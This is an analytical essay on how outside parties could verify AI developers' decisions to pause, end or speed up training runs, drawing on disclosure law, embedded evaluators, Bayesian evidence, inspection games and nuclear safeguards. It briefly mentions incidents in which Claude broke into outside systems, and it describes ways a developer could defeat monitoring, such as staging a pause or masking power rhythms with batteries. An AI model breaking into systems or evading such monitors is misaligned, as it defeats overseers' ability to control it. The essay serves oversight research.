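The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers allocate chips before a large run, so they may have to notify the Commission before the run ends. But they don't have to report how the run compares with their earlier plan, or tell the Commission if they later pause or abandon it. The Act applies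 to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover one that a developer keeps for its own research.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes slightly further. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. If a company moved that estimate earlier, it could be a sign of acceleration or of better training methods. Signatories to the transparency chapter also record how long training took, in days and in chip-days, and the EU's AI Office can ask for the record. If the chip-days are too few for the number of chips and the length of the run, training might have stopped for a while.

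California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require developers to report that they stopped training in response to an incident or assessment. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents but does not require developers to report stopping training either.

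American securities law requires companies to disclose some decisions because they affect investors. A listed company must report certain events, such as bankruptcy or the departure of its chief executive, within four business days, but a training pause is not one of them. The company could still have to disclose a pause in a quarterly report or prospectus if it mattered enough to investors.

| Rule | Must a developer report a pause or termination? | Must it report an acceleration? | What it must report, to whom and how fast |
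|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No, though an earlier run may bring an earlier notice | Models that pass the risk test, to the Commission within two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | No, though training records may show a gap | No, though a forecast may change | Safety frameworks and model reports, to the AI Office; training records on request |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Critical safety incidents, to the state within 15 days; some risk summaries every three months |
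| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours |
| US securities law | Only if it is important to investors and a filing must cover it | The same | Filings to the SEC and the public, usually quarterly |

These laws restrict false statements more than silence. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so a company that falsely claimed to have paused training for safety could break the law. Securities law is similar. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, though a misleading half-truth can. A developer that never mentions its training schedule therefore faces little legal risk under either law.

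Whistleblower protection also has a gap. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A pretraining engineer who revealed that the company had secretly moved a training run forward might not qualify, because the engineer's job may not include managing these risks and the company may not have broken any rule. Dodd-Frank would protect the engineer only if the secrecy also involved a possible securities violation.

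### Evaluators with desks and badges

Since the law requires so little, developers have begun to offer access voluntarily. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. He called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said the evaluators could check "nuts and bolts" practice against the company's claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

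On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work, not whether it has changed its training plans.

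Anthropic had a team from METR, an outside evaluator, in place by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

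This access could cover most of what a verifier needs to confirm a pause, but METR can't see legally privileged information. Anthropic's lawyers presumably discussed the postponed run when they drafted the share prospectus, so some of the best evidence about the decision may be in documents METR can't see. A company that wanted to hide its reasons could also send more of its planning through its lawyers. METR can't see customer data or model architecture either, but these matter less for establishing when a decision was made.

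METR's team was already working inside Anthropic when the company announced the delay on 30 November, but METR is not known to have publicly confirmed the original start date. OpenAI has moved more slowly, or at least more quietly, and there is no public sign that it has a resident team with the access METR has at Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators, which would stop the arrangement from depending on each company's goodwill.

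### What METR's access has settled so far

METR's work at Anthropic began with narrower reviews. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It warned that these methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In 2026 it also signed an agreement to investigate the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, could be extended if both sides agreed, and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. A verifier would want similar access to information about training decisions.

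METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little of an insider's evidence may reach the public. The assessment concerned AI speeding up research, not whether leaders had decided to train faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

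Even the people doing the research find it difficult to tell how much AI has sped it up, and that uncertainty may make decisions look harder to verify than they are. Anybody who has seen both schedules can easily tell whether the company moved a start date from November to January. METR could report the answer in a sentence that revealed very little to competitors.

The reasons for a decision would be harder to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material. An evaluator would need to discuss that information to show that a run was delayed for safety reasons and not because chips arrived late. The public would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

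### Secrecy, friendship and fear

Companies object most strongly to losing trade secrets. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's terms with METR partly address this concern. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and keeps its work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The categories of information that can be redacted are fixed in advance.

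Some auditors think this concedes too much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He was responding to Amodei's September proposal, before the METR terms were public. Redaction is a more serious problem for a full safety audit than for verifying a decision, because dates and a yes-or-no finding can survive heavy redaction.

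Critics also doubt that resident evaluators will stay independent. Chiodo worries that they will go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is already too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic replies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This doesn't address friendships, and Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access.

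Amodei himself made the case for outside checks when he wrote of Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The same problem arises, less severely, when a company picks its evaluators and redacts their findings. Inspectors appointed and paid by a government would be harder for the company to remove, though they too could become friendly with the people they inspect.

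Having a small audit team is less of a problem for verifying decisions. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which six people can't do at a company of Anthropic's size. But a few people could follow the training schedule if the company let them into the right meetings. Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people and that a million documents are as useless to them as none, which fits this task well.

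Some other mechanisms face a more serious objection because they involve surveillance of staff. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on work devices and secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their phones. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and suggests automated analysis that passes on only signs of a violation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because they could be abused. A verifier has little need for such tools to check training decisions, because most employees don't take part in them. Reading the planning documents and interviewing a few dozen people would be less intrusive and probably more informative.

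The July letter suggests that many employees are willing to speak about the pace of AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, so signing it was much safer than exposing a decision that an employer wanted to hide.

The people who know most are the hardest to protect from retaliation. If 300 people know that a run has stopped but only ten know that it will never restart, an anonymous report that it will never restart leaves the company with only ten suspects. Anonymous channels and rewards do little about this. Routine private interviews help more, because all ten would have to attend and the company would not know which of them had talked. METR asked for private staff interviews in October, the day before Anthropic announced its access. In a state project, where an informer might risk prison, all ten might hide the decision even in compulsory interviews.

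## Combining the evidence to classify a decision

When nobody who knows the plan will talk, a verifier has to work from weaker evidence, such as a meter reading, a news story about staff moves or a rumour. Each of these fits several explanations, so the verifier must judge which explanation best fits all the evidence and how confident to be in it.

### Bayes' rule and a rhythm that disappears

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The verifier lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability. It then estimates how likely the new evidence would be if each explanation were true, and multiplies the two numbers. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities. For an explanation *H* and evidence *E*:

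P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ the sum of the same product over every explanation

Suppose the training rhythm in a site's electricity use disappears for 14 days while its total power stays high. Reports then appear that staff have moved to security work. Finally, an employee reports that the run has a set restart date. The table shows the updated probabilities after each piece of evidence. The inputs are illustrative guesses, since nobody has measured how often these events happen.

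| | Planned end | Fault | Move to another site | Pause | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of the lost rhythm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Updated probability** | 69% | 3% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Likelihood of the staff transfers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Updated probability** | 42% | 2% | 4% | 45% | 8% |
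| Likelihood of the employee's report | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| **Updated probability** | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 95% | 0.6% |

The lost rhythm is the only physical evidence here, and it barely changes the probability of a pause. A planned end was already much more likely than a pause, and it would produce the same reading slightly more often. The reading mainly makes a fault less likely, based on guesses that engineers fix most faults within two weeks and that a broken cluster draws less power.

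The transfers matter more because they are six times as likely under a pause as under a planned end, but they still leave the two explanations almost equally likely. The employee's report is 25 times as likely under a pause as under any other explanation, which nearly settles the question in favor of a pause.

The starting probabilities matter as much as the evidence. If the verifier had seen the schedule and knew that the run had months to go, it might cut the starting probability of a planned end to 0.05 and raise the others in proportion. Given the lost rhythm and the transfers, the probability of a pause would then be 75 per cent without the employee's evidence.

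### Two reports from one source

Multiplying likelihoods this way assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that, given the true explanation, one piece does not make another more or less likely. News reports are often not independent. Suppose a second newspaper also reports the restart date. If the verifier counts its story as independent evidence, the probability of a pause rises from 95 to 99.8 per cent. But if both stories came from the same employee, the probability should stay at 95 per cent.

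The same employee might also be the source of the story about staff transfers, in which case both claims would rest on one person's word. If the verifier counted only the stronger claim, the restart date, the probability of a pause would be 78 per cent. A pause would still be the most likely explanation, but the probability of another explanation would be more than four times as high as when both claims are counted.

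Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a flaw. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three may be less independent than they seem, because a loyal workforce could defeat all of them. A meter reading and a witness together are therefore usually stronger evidence than two witnesses.

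### Termination and acceleration

A termination is harder to establish than a pause because its starting probability is only 3 per cent. If the employee had reported that the run would never restart, and this report were as strong as the earlier one (with a probability of 0.5 under a termination and 0.02 otherwise), the probability of a termination would rise from 8 to 67 per cent. The equivalent report raised the probability of a pause to 95 per cent.

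Waiting would make the classification more certain but delay it. If six months pass with no restart and no new model, and this is nine times as likely after a termination as under the other explanations, the probability of a termination reaches 95 per cent.

Checking for an acceleration requires a different list of explanations. Suppose a training rhythm appears at a site that had only served customers. A surge in customer use probably wouldn't cause that, which leaves a planned start (probability 0.7), a move from another site (0.2) and an acceleration (0.1). The rhythm is about equally likely under all three, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

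Now suppose the developer hurriedly rents gas turbines, which is five times as likely under an acceleration as under the others. Acceleration rises to 36 per cent, with a planned start still ahead at 50. Next, the verifier finds a months-old copy of the schedule that gives a later start date. That all but rules out a planned start and lifts acceleration to 69 per cent. But a move is still at 27 per cent, because an older run could have arrived at the site before the new one was due. If meters at the developer's other sites show that no training stopped there, acceleration reaches about 93 per cent. (This takes the schedule as 25 times, and the meter readings as 18 times, less likely under the explanation they count against.)

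Evidence that separates one pair of explanations may be useless for another:

| Explanations to separate | Evidence that helps | Evidence that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or planned end | The original schedule; a restart date; transfers to security work | A lost rhythm; a building that stays hot |
| Pause or termination | A restart date or condition; a later restart | A lost rhythm; staff transfers |
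| Pause or fault | The order to stop, and who gave it; repair records | A lost rhythm in the first few days |
| Pause or move | Meters at the developer's other sites | A lost rhythm at one site |
| Termination or planned end | The original schedule; tests or release of a finished model | A run that never restarts |
| Acceleration or planned start | An old copy of the schedule; hurried power supplies | A new rhythm; large chip contracts |
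| Acceleration or move | Meters at the developer's other sites | A new rhythm; an old copy of the schedule |
| Acceleration or customer demand | The rhythm in electricity use | Rising total power; large chip contracts |

Documents help with more of these pairs than any instrument does. Meters are best at ruling out moves and customer demand.

### One alarm among 200 sites

So far the verifier has been looking at a single site that had already attracted attention. A verifier that monitors many sites will also get alarms from innocent ones. If it tests 200 sites every day at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it can expect

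200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73 false alarms a year.

Suppose one hidden run a year starts somewhere among those sites and the test always catches it. The verifier then gets 74 alarms, of which one is real. When hidden runs are this rare, an alarm from even a very accurate test is weak evidence on its own, with a 1.4 per cent chance of being right.

The 0.1 per cent figure is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent, which would mean about 37 to 320 false alarms a year.

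The verifier could avoid nearly all false alarms by never restarting the test. The 0.1 per cent limit would then cover the whole period of observation, and the 200 sites would produce about 0.2 false alarms in total. But innocent recordings lower the running product, so after an innocent year even a blatant new run would take about 20 days to raise it back to the alarm level. A verifier that wants to date a decision would probably do better to restart the test often and investigate the false alarms.

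If the verifier retests each flagged site the next day, and the errors are independent, it will see only 0.07 false double alarms a year, and about 93 per cent of double alarms will be real. But the errors may not be independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background at a real site could produce related false alarms over weeks. A site that runs large batches of inference every night, for example, could fail both tests for the same reason. A different kind of check, such as a visit or an interview, would be more informative than repeating the measurement.

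Nobody knows how rare hidden runs are, particularly at sites the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Smaller known companies and Chinese organisations hold many of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which is enough for a run of Grok 4's size. Finding no hidden runs at 200 monitored sites is therefore only weak evidence that there are none elsewhere, though the untraced chips are not themselves evidence of a hidden run.

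### Answers that arrive too late

A verifier that identifies an acceleration only after the run has finished can assign blame but can't affect the run. If timing didn't matter, the verifier would do best to wait for all the evidence before raising an alarm, as Avenhaus and Okada (1992) suggest in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. When timing does matter, waiting to become more certain leaves less time for anyone to respond.

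Nuclear inspectors express this as a deadline. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. It ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI training, the equivalent could be the time needed to finish the forbidden run, which would be a little over a week for a run of Grok 4's size at Abilene.

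Periodic inspections would struggle to meet that deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse an inspector who fixes *k* visits in advance during a period of length *L*, with a thorough check at the end that misses nothing. Each visit misses a violation with probability *β*. The operator will cheat at some point and can choose to start just after a visit. If both sides play as well as they can, the average time to detection is

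*L* ÷ (1 + *k*(1 − *β*)).

If an inspector makes 11 visits a year and every visit during a run detects it, detection takes a month on average. If each visit has only a 50% chance of detecting the run, it takes nearly two months. In either case, the run at Abilene would usually be over by then. With a 50% chance per visit, the inspector would need about 100 visits a year to cut the average to a week. Continuous meters are much better suited to detecting a run in time, so visits can be used to find out why it is happening.

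The deadline for detecting a violation can also get shorter during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and one six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumed training at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. If the cheating began after a year, a verifier that took ten months to find it would be too late, even if it had promised only to detect violations within a year. These figures come from a scenario that assumes compute doubles every six months, but the window would shrink in any pause that let chips accumulate.

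### Staged pauses and other deception

Bayes' rule can give a badly wrong answer if the list of explanations omits the true one. The worked example left out a staged pause, in which the developer keeps training while pretending to have stopped. A developer might do this to appear compliant with an agreement or to persuade rivals to slow down.

Suppose the verifier adds a staged pause with a starting probability of 2 per cent and reduces the others slightly. A competent deceiver would arrange for all the expected evidence to appear, so the verifier gives the lost rhythm, the staff transfers and the leaked restart date a likelihood of 0.9 each if the pause is staged. After all three, the probability of a staged pause has risen from 2 to 44 per cent, and that of a genuine one has fallen from 95 to 53. The evidence counts strongly against honest alternatives, but it does little to distinguish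 a genuine pause from one staged to produce the same evidence.

The verifier therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake. A developer could hide the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge in time with each training step, so that the site's meter shows a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the batteries would cost money but would not slow the training. They suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since their charging would follow the same rhythm. If the second meter showed no rhythm, and that reading were 18 times as likely under a genuine pause as under a staged one, the probability of a genuine pause would return to 91 per cent.

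A developer that had stopped training could also pretend to continue by running a meaningless job with the same rhythm as a training run. It might do this to reassure investors or to convince a rival that it was too far ahead to catch. This seems less likely than a staged pause because it would tie up valuable chips, but a verifier that treated every strong rhythm as training would mistake the job for a real run.

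A verifier could sensibly keep a list of harmless cycles at each site, such as those from the chips' own power controls, and ignore alarms at their frequencies. But a developer that knew the list could evade detection by adjusting its training to match one of those frequencies.

### The cost of being wrong

How sure a verifier needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If it misses an acceleration, the developer gains a lead and other parties lose their chance to respond. If it wrongly accuses a developer of accelerating, rivals may speed up in response and the accused developer may decide that restraint is pointless, which could cause the race that verification was supposed to prevent.

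If a false charge costs *F* and a missed acceleration costs *M*, the verifier should make the charge only when the probability of an acceleration exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

With equal costs, that means 50 per cent. If a false charge is four times as costly, it means 80.

Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how sure a country in a two-country pause should be that the other is racing before it restarts. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Compared with waiting, a country that restarts gains 0.4 if the alarm is true, and loses 1.5 if the alarm is false and the other country follows. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the alarm is true. The lone alarm above, at 1.4 per cent, is far below this threshold. Gan's own calculations assume that every alarm is true,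 and the payoffs are illustrative, so the 79 per cent is only a rough guide to how cautious a country might need to be.

The verifier could ask the developer for an explanation or request a visit, rather than stay silent or make a public accusation. If the suspicion proved false, these steps would do much less harm than an accusation, so they make sense even when the suspicion is far less likely to be correct.

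### Setting a threshold against an opponent who adapts

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the thing it measures doesn't change in response to the test, but a developer that knows the verifier's threshold will plan around it. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) call this an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether another party is following a rule it may want to break. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the earliest work on such games in the 1960s.

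*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on public transport, where a passenger who cares only about money compares the fare with the expected fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, checking 5 per cent of passengers makes the expected fine equal the fare. Checking more would deter all such passengers, but the inspectors would then collect no fines from them.

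For arms control, Avenhaus supposes that a violator gains *d* if the inspector misses the violation and loses *b* if the inspector finds it. Complying is worth zero. If the test misses with probability *β*, cheating is worth *dβ* − *b*(1 − *β*) on average, so it doesn't pay as long as

*β* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *d*).

The test can miss almost half of all violations and still deter them if the gain from a violation equals the penalty, but it must miss fewer than one in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty.

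False alarms complicate verification because they harm both sides. Suppose the verifier decides each time whether to run a test with a fixed false alarm rate. If the developer always complied, every alarm would be false, so the verifier would stop testing, and the developer could then cheat safely. The stable result is that the verifier sometimes tests and the developer sometimes cheats. If the test catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent cases, and a false alarm harms the verifier as much as catching a violation helps it, the developer cheats about 5 per cent of the time.

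In Avenhaus's solution, the verifier commits to testing every time and announces its threshold in advance. The verifier chooses the false alarm rate at which cheating just stops being worthwhile, and the developer complies. The threshold has to be public because the developer must know how strict the test is to be convinced that cheating isn't worthwhile.

The next table applies this to a simple test. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that hidden training raises the average score by three standard deviations, and that a false accusation harms the developer a fifth as much as a true one.

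| Gain from cheating, compared with the penalty | Highest miss rate that still deters | False alarm rate the verifier must accept | False alarms a year, 200 sites tested daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% | About 100 |
| Three times | 25% | 1% | About 740 |
| Nine times | 10% | 4% | About 3,200 |

The more tempting it is for a developer to secretly accelerate training, the more false alarms the verifier has to tolerate. A larger penalty would reduce false alarms even with the same meters.

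These figures assume that each violation faces only one test, but a two-week run would face 14. If the tests missed independently, each test in the middle row could miss 91 per cent of the time and the series would still deter violations. The verifier could then require much stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and expect a false alarm only about once in two years. But half of the hidden runs would go unnoticed for at least a week. Repetition would also help less than this calculation suggests, because a disguise that fooled one test would tend to fool the next.

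Avenhaus and Krieger say that inspectors usually choose a conventional false alarm rate, such as 1 or 5 per cent. They know of no case in which anyone has applied the strategic method, because it requires the verifier to know what both sides stand to gain and lose. A verifier would have to guess these values for an AI developer, but one that picks 1 per cent out of habit is also making an unexamined guess about the developer's temptation.

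Deterrence can also succeed when detection is poor. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, yet a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Two years into the pause, the same monitoring would offer only a 17 per cent chance of timely detection, because the follower could catch up much faster. Doubling the monitoring would restore deterrence but cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. On Gan's assumptions, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

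These calculations apply only if detection brings a penalty. If no law or agreement forbids a developer from speeding up, it suffers little beyond embarrassment when caught, so *b* is close to zero and even an excellent test will not deter it.

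## How nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies judge decisions

Governments have long tried to work out whether other countries have decided to build nuclear weapons, stop building them or give them up. Even with treaties, inspectors, spies and the threat of sanctions, they have often needed years. Iran secretly halted its weapons work in 2003, and the US took four years to find out. Iraq secretly destroyed banned weapons in 1991, and confirming this took 13 years and an invasion. When South Africa and Libya opened their records, inspectors confirmed most of what mattered within months.

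### Uranium accounts and the "broader conclusion"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, works rather like an auditor. Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check the country's books against their own measurements. For each facility and period they calculate

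material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because nobody can measure a working plant perfectly. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the records could be wrong by 80 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and visits.

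The IAEA doesn't need to establish a motive when nuclear material is missing from the accounts. The standard agreement tells inspectors to look for material diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown". If 25 kg of highly enriched uranium disappears, the IAEA can raise the alarm without showing that anyone decided to build a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its board found in June 2025 that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, a finding that left open what Iran's leaders wanted.

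The best result a country can get is the broader conclusion, which is the IAEA's finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

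The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only if it finds no sign that a country has diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The conclusion covers the past year. It does not rule out that the country's leaders want a bomb, that a physicist has sketched a design, or that the government will change its mind later. A government could secretly decide to build a bomb and keep the broader conclusion until someone acted on the decision in a way that inspectors could notice.

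This works fairly well for nuclear weapons because the material is the hardest part to get. A government that has decided to build a bomb but can't obtain uranium or plutonium isn't an immediate danger. The closest equivalent for AI would be a finding that all of a country's known chips had done only declared work during the year. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had postponed a run or was about to start one.

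### A rule triggered by a decision

One IAEA rule, Code 3.1, does depend on a decision. It sets when a country must tell the agency about a new nuclear facility, and it appears in the detailed arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement. The 1976 version required notice no later than 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). By then a plant could be nearly finished, which left the IAEA too little time to prepare, so it changed the rule in the early 1990s. The modified code requires a country to supply design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise construction, whichever comes first, and to send more detail as the design develops.

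The two versions can require a country to declare the same plant years apart. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, much of it underground. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran was then under the 180-day rule, so it did not yet have to declare the plant. It accepted the modified code in February 2003.

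In March 2007, after new UN sanctions, Iran announced that it was returning to the old version of the code. The IAEA replied that a country can't drop the modified code on its own. The disagreement became serious in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders exposed the plant publicly. Iran said its decision to build the plant dated from the second half of 2007, after it had renounced the modified code. It said the site had begun as part of a civil-defence programme. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and foreign sources had told it that design work on the plant started in 2006.

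If the sources were right, Iran had broken the rule even on its own reading of when the rule applied. Both sides agreed about what was in the mountain but disputed when Iran had decided to put it there. Pictures of a tunnel don't show what it was meant to hold, so the IAEA asked for design documents and access to the companies involved. A verifier would need the same kinds of evidence in a dispute over when an AI developer had planned to start training.

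Iran agreed to the modified code again as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, according to South Asian Voices, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA considers the code still legally binding. Iran has since publicly announced plans for several reactors without sending the agency the early design information the code requires.

Even when inspectors know about a decision, they may be unable to check how it is carried out. On 12 June 2025, Iran announced that the head of its atomic energy organisation had ordered a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (IRNA, *Iran orders new enrichment plant in response to 'politically motivated' I.A.E.A. resolution*, 2025). The same day, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant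 was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November, the US, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

### Iran's secret halt of 2003

The US intelligence agencies' joint judgement on Iran, a National Intelligence Estimate completed in November 2007, is probably the best-documented attempt to verify a concealed pause. Its opening judgement, made "with high confidence", was that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". Two years earlier the agencies had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

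Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reprints the key judgements. The agencies were much surer about what Iran had done than about what it meant to do:

| Judgement in 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iranian military bodies worked on nuclear weapons, under government direction, until autumn 2003 | High |
| Iran halted that work in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
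| The halt covered the whole weapons programme | Moderate, according to the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option of developing nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | The agencies did not know |
| Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely | Too little intelligence to judge |

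The agencies used "high confidence" to mean that the information was good or that the question allowed a solid answer. They warned that such judgements could still be wrong.

The agencies nearly published the opposite conclusion, in a June 2007 draft that essentially repeated their 2005 findings. But new intelligence had been arriving since the start of the year, and they delayed the estimate to check whether Iran had planted it. They reassessed their old sources in light of the new ones and wrote an annex on other explanations. The final version had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, spent several afternoons challenging the two officials most responsible for the estimate to prove their case.

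The evidence has never been published in full. *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that it included notes of discussions among Iranian military officers, some of whom complained about the order to stop. If so, satellites could not have supplied the decisive evidence. People complain about a pause only if they believe it is real, so the complaints are fairly good evidence of one, provided nobody staged them.

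Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Phillips (2008) objected in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that the public summary left out the evidence behind the reversal. The same complaint applies to the redacted METR report on Anthropic. Neither case is easy to fix, because publishing the evidence could expose a source or a trade secret.

A more damaging criticism concerned what "nuclear weapons program" meant. In a footnote that most readers missed, the agencies limited the term to weapon design and related work, and to covert uranium processing and enrichment. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. Treverton points out that how soon Iran could have a bomb depended more on its supply of bomb material than on weapon design. The agencies barely changed their estimate of when Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium, which was probably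 between 2010 and 2015. As with Anthropic's postponed training run, outsiders could correctly identify the pause but misjudge how much it mattered.

Critics also asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt. The agencies were not sure they would notice quickly, and they called even a decision to abandon nuclear weapons "inherently reversible".

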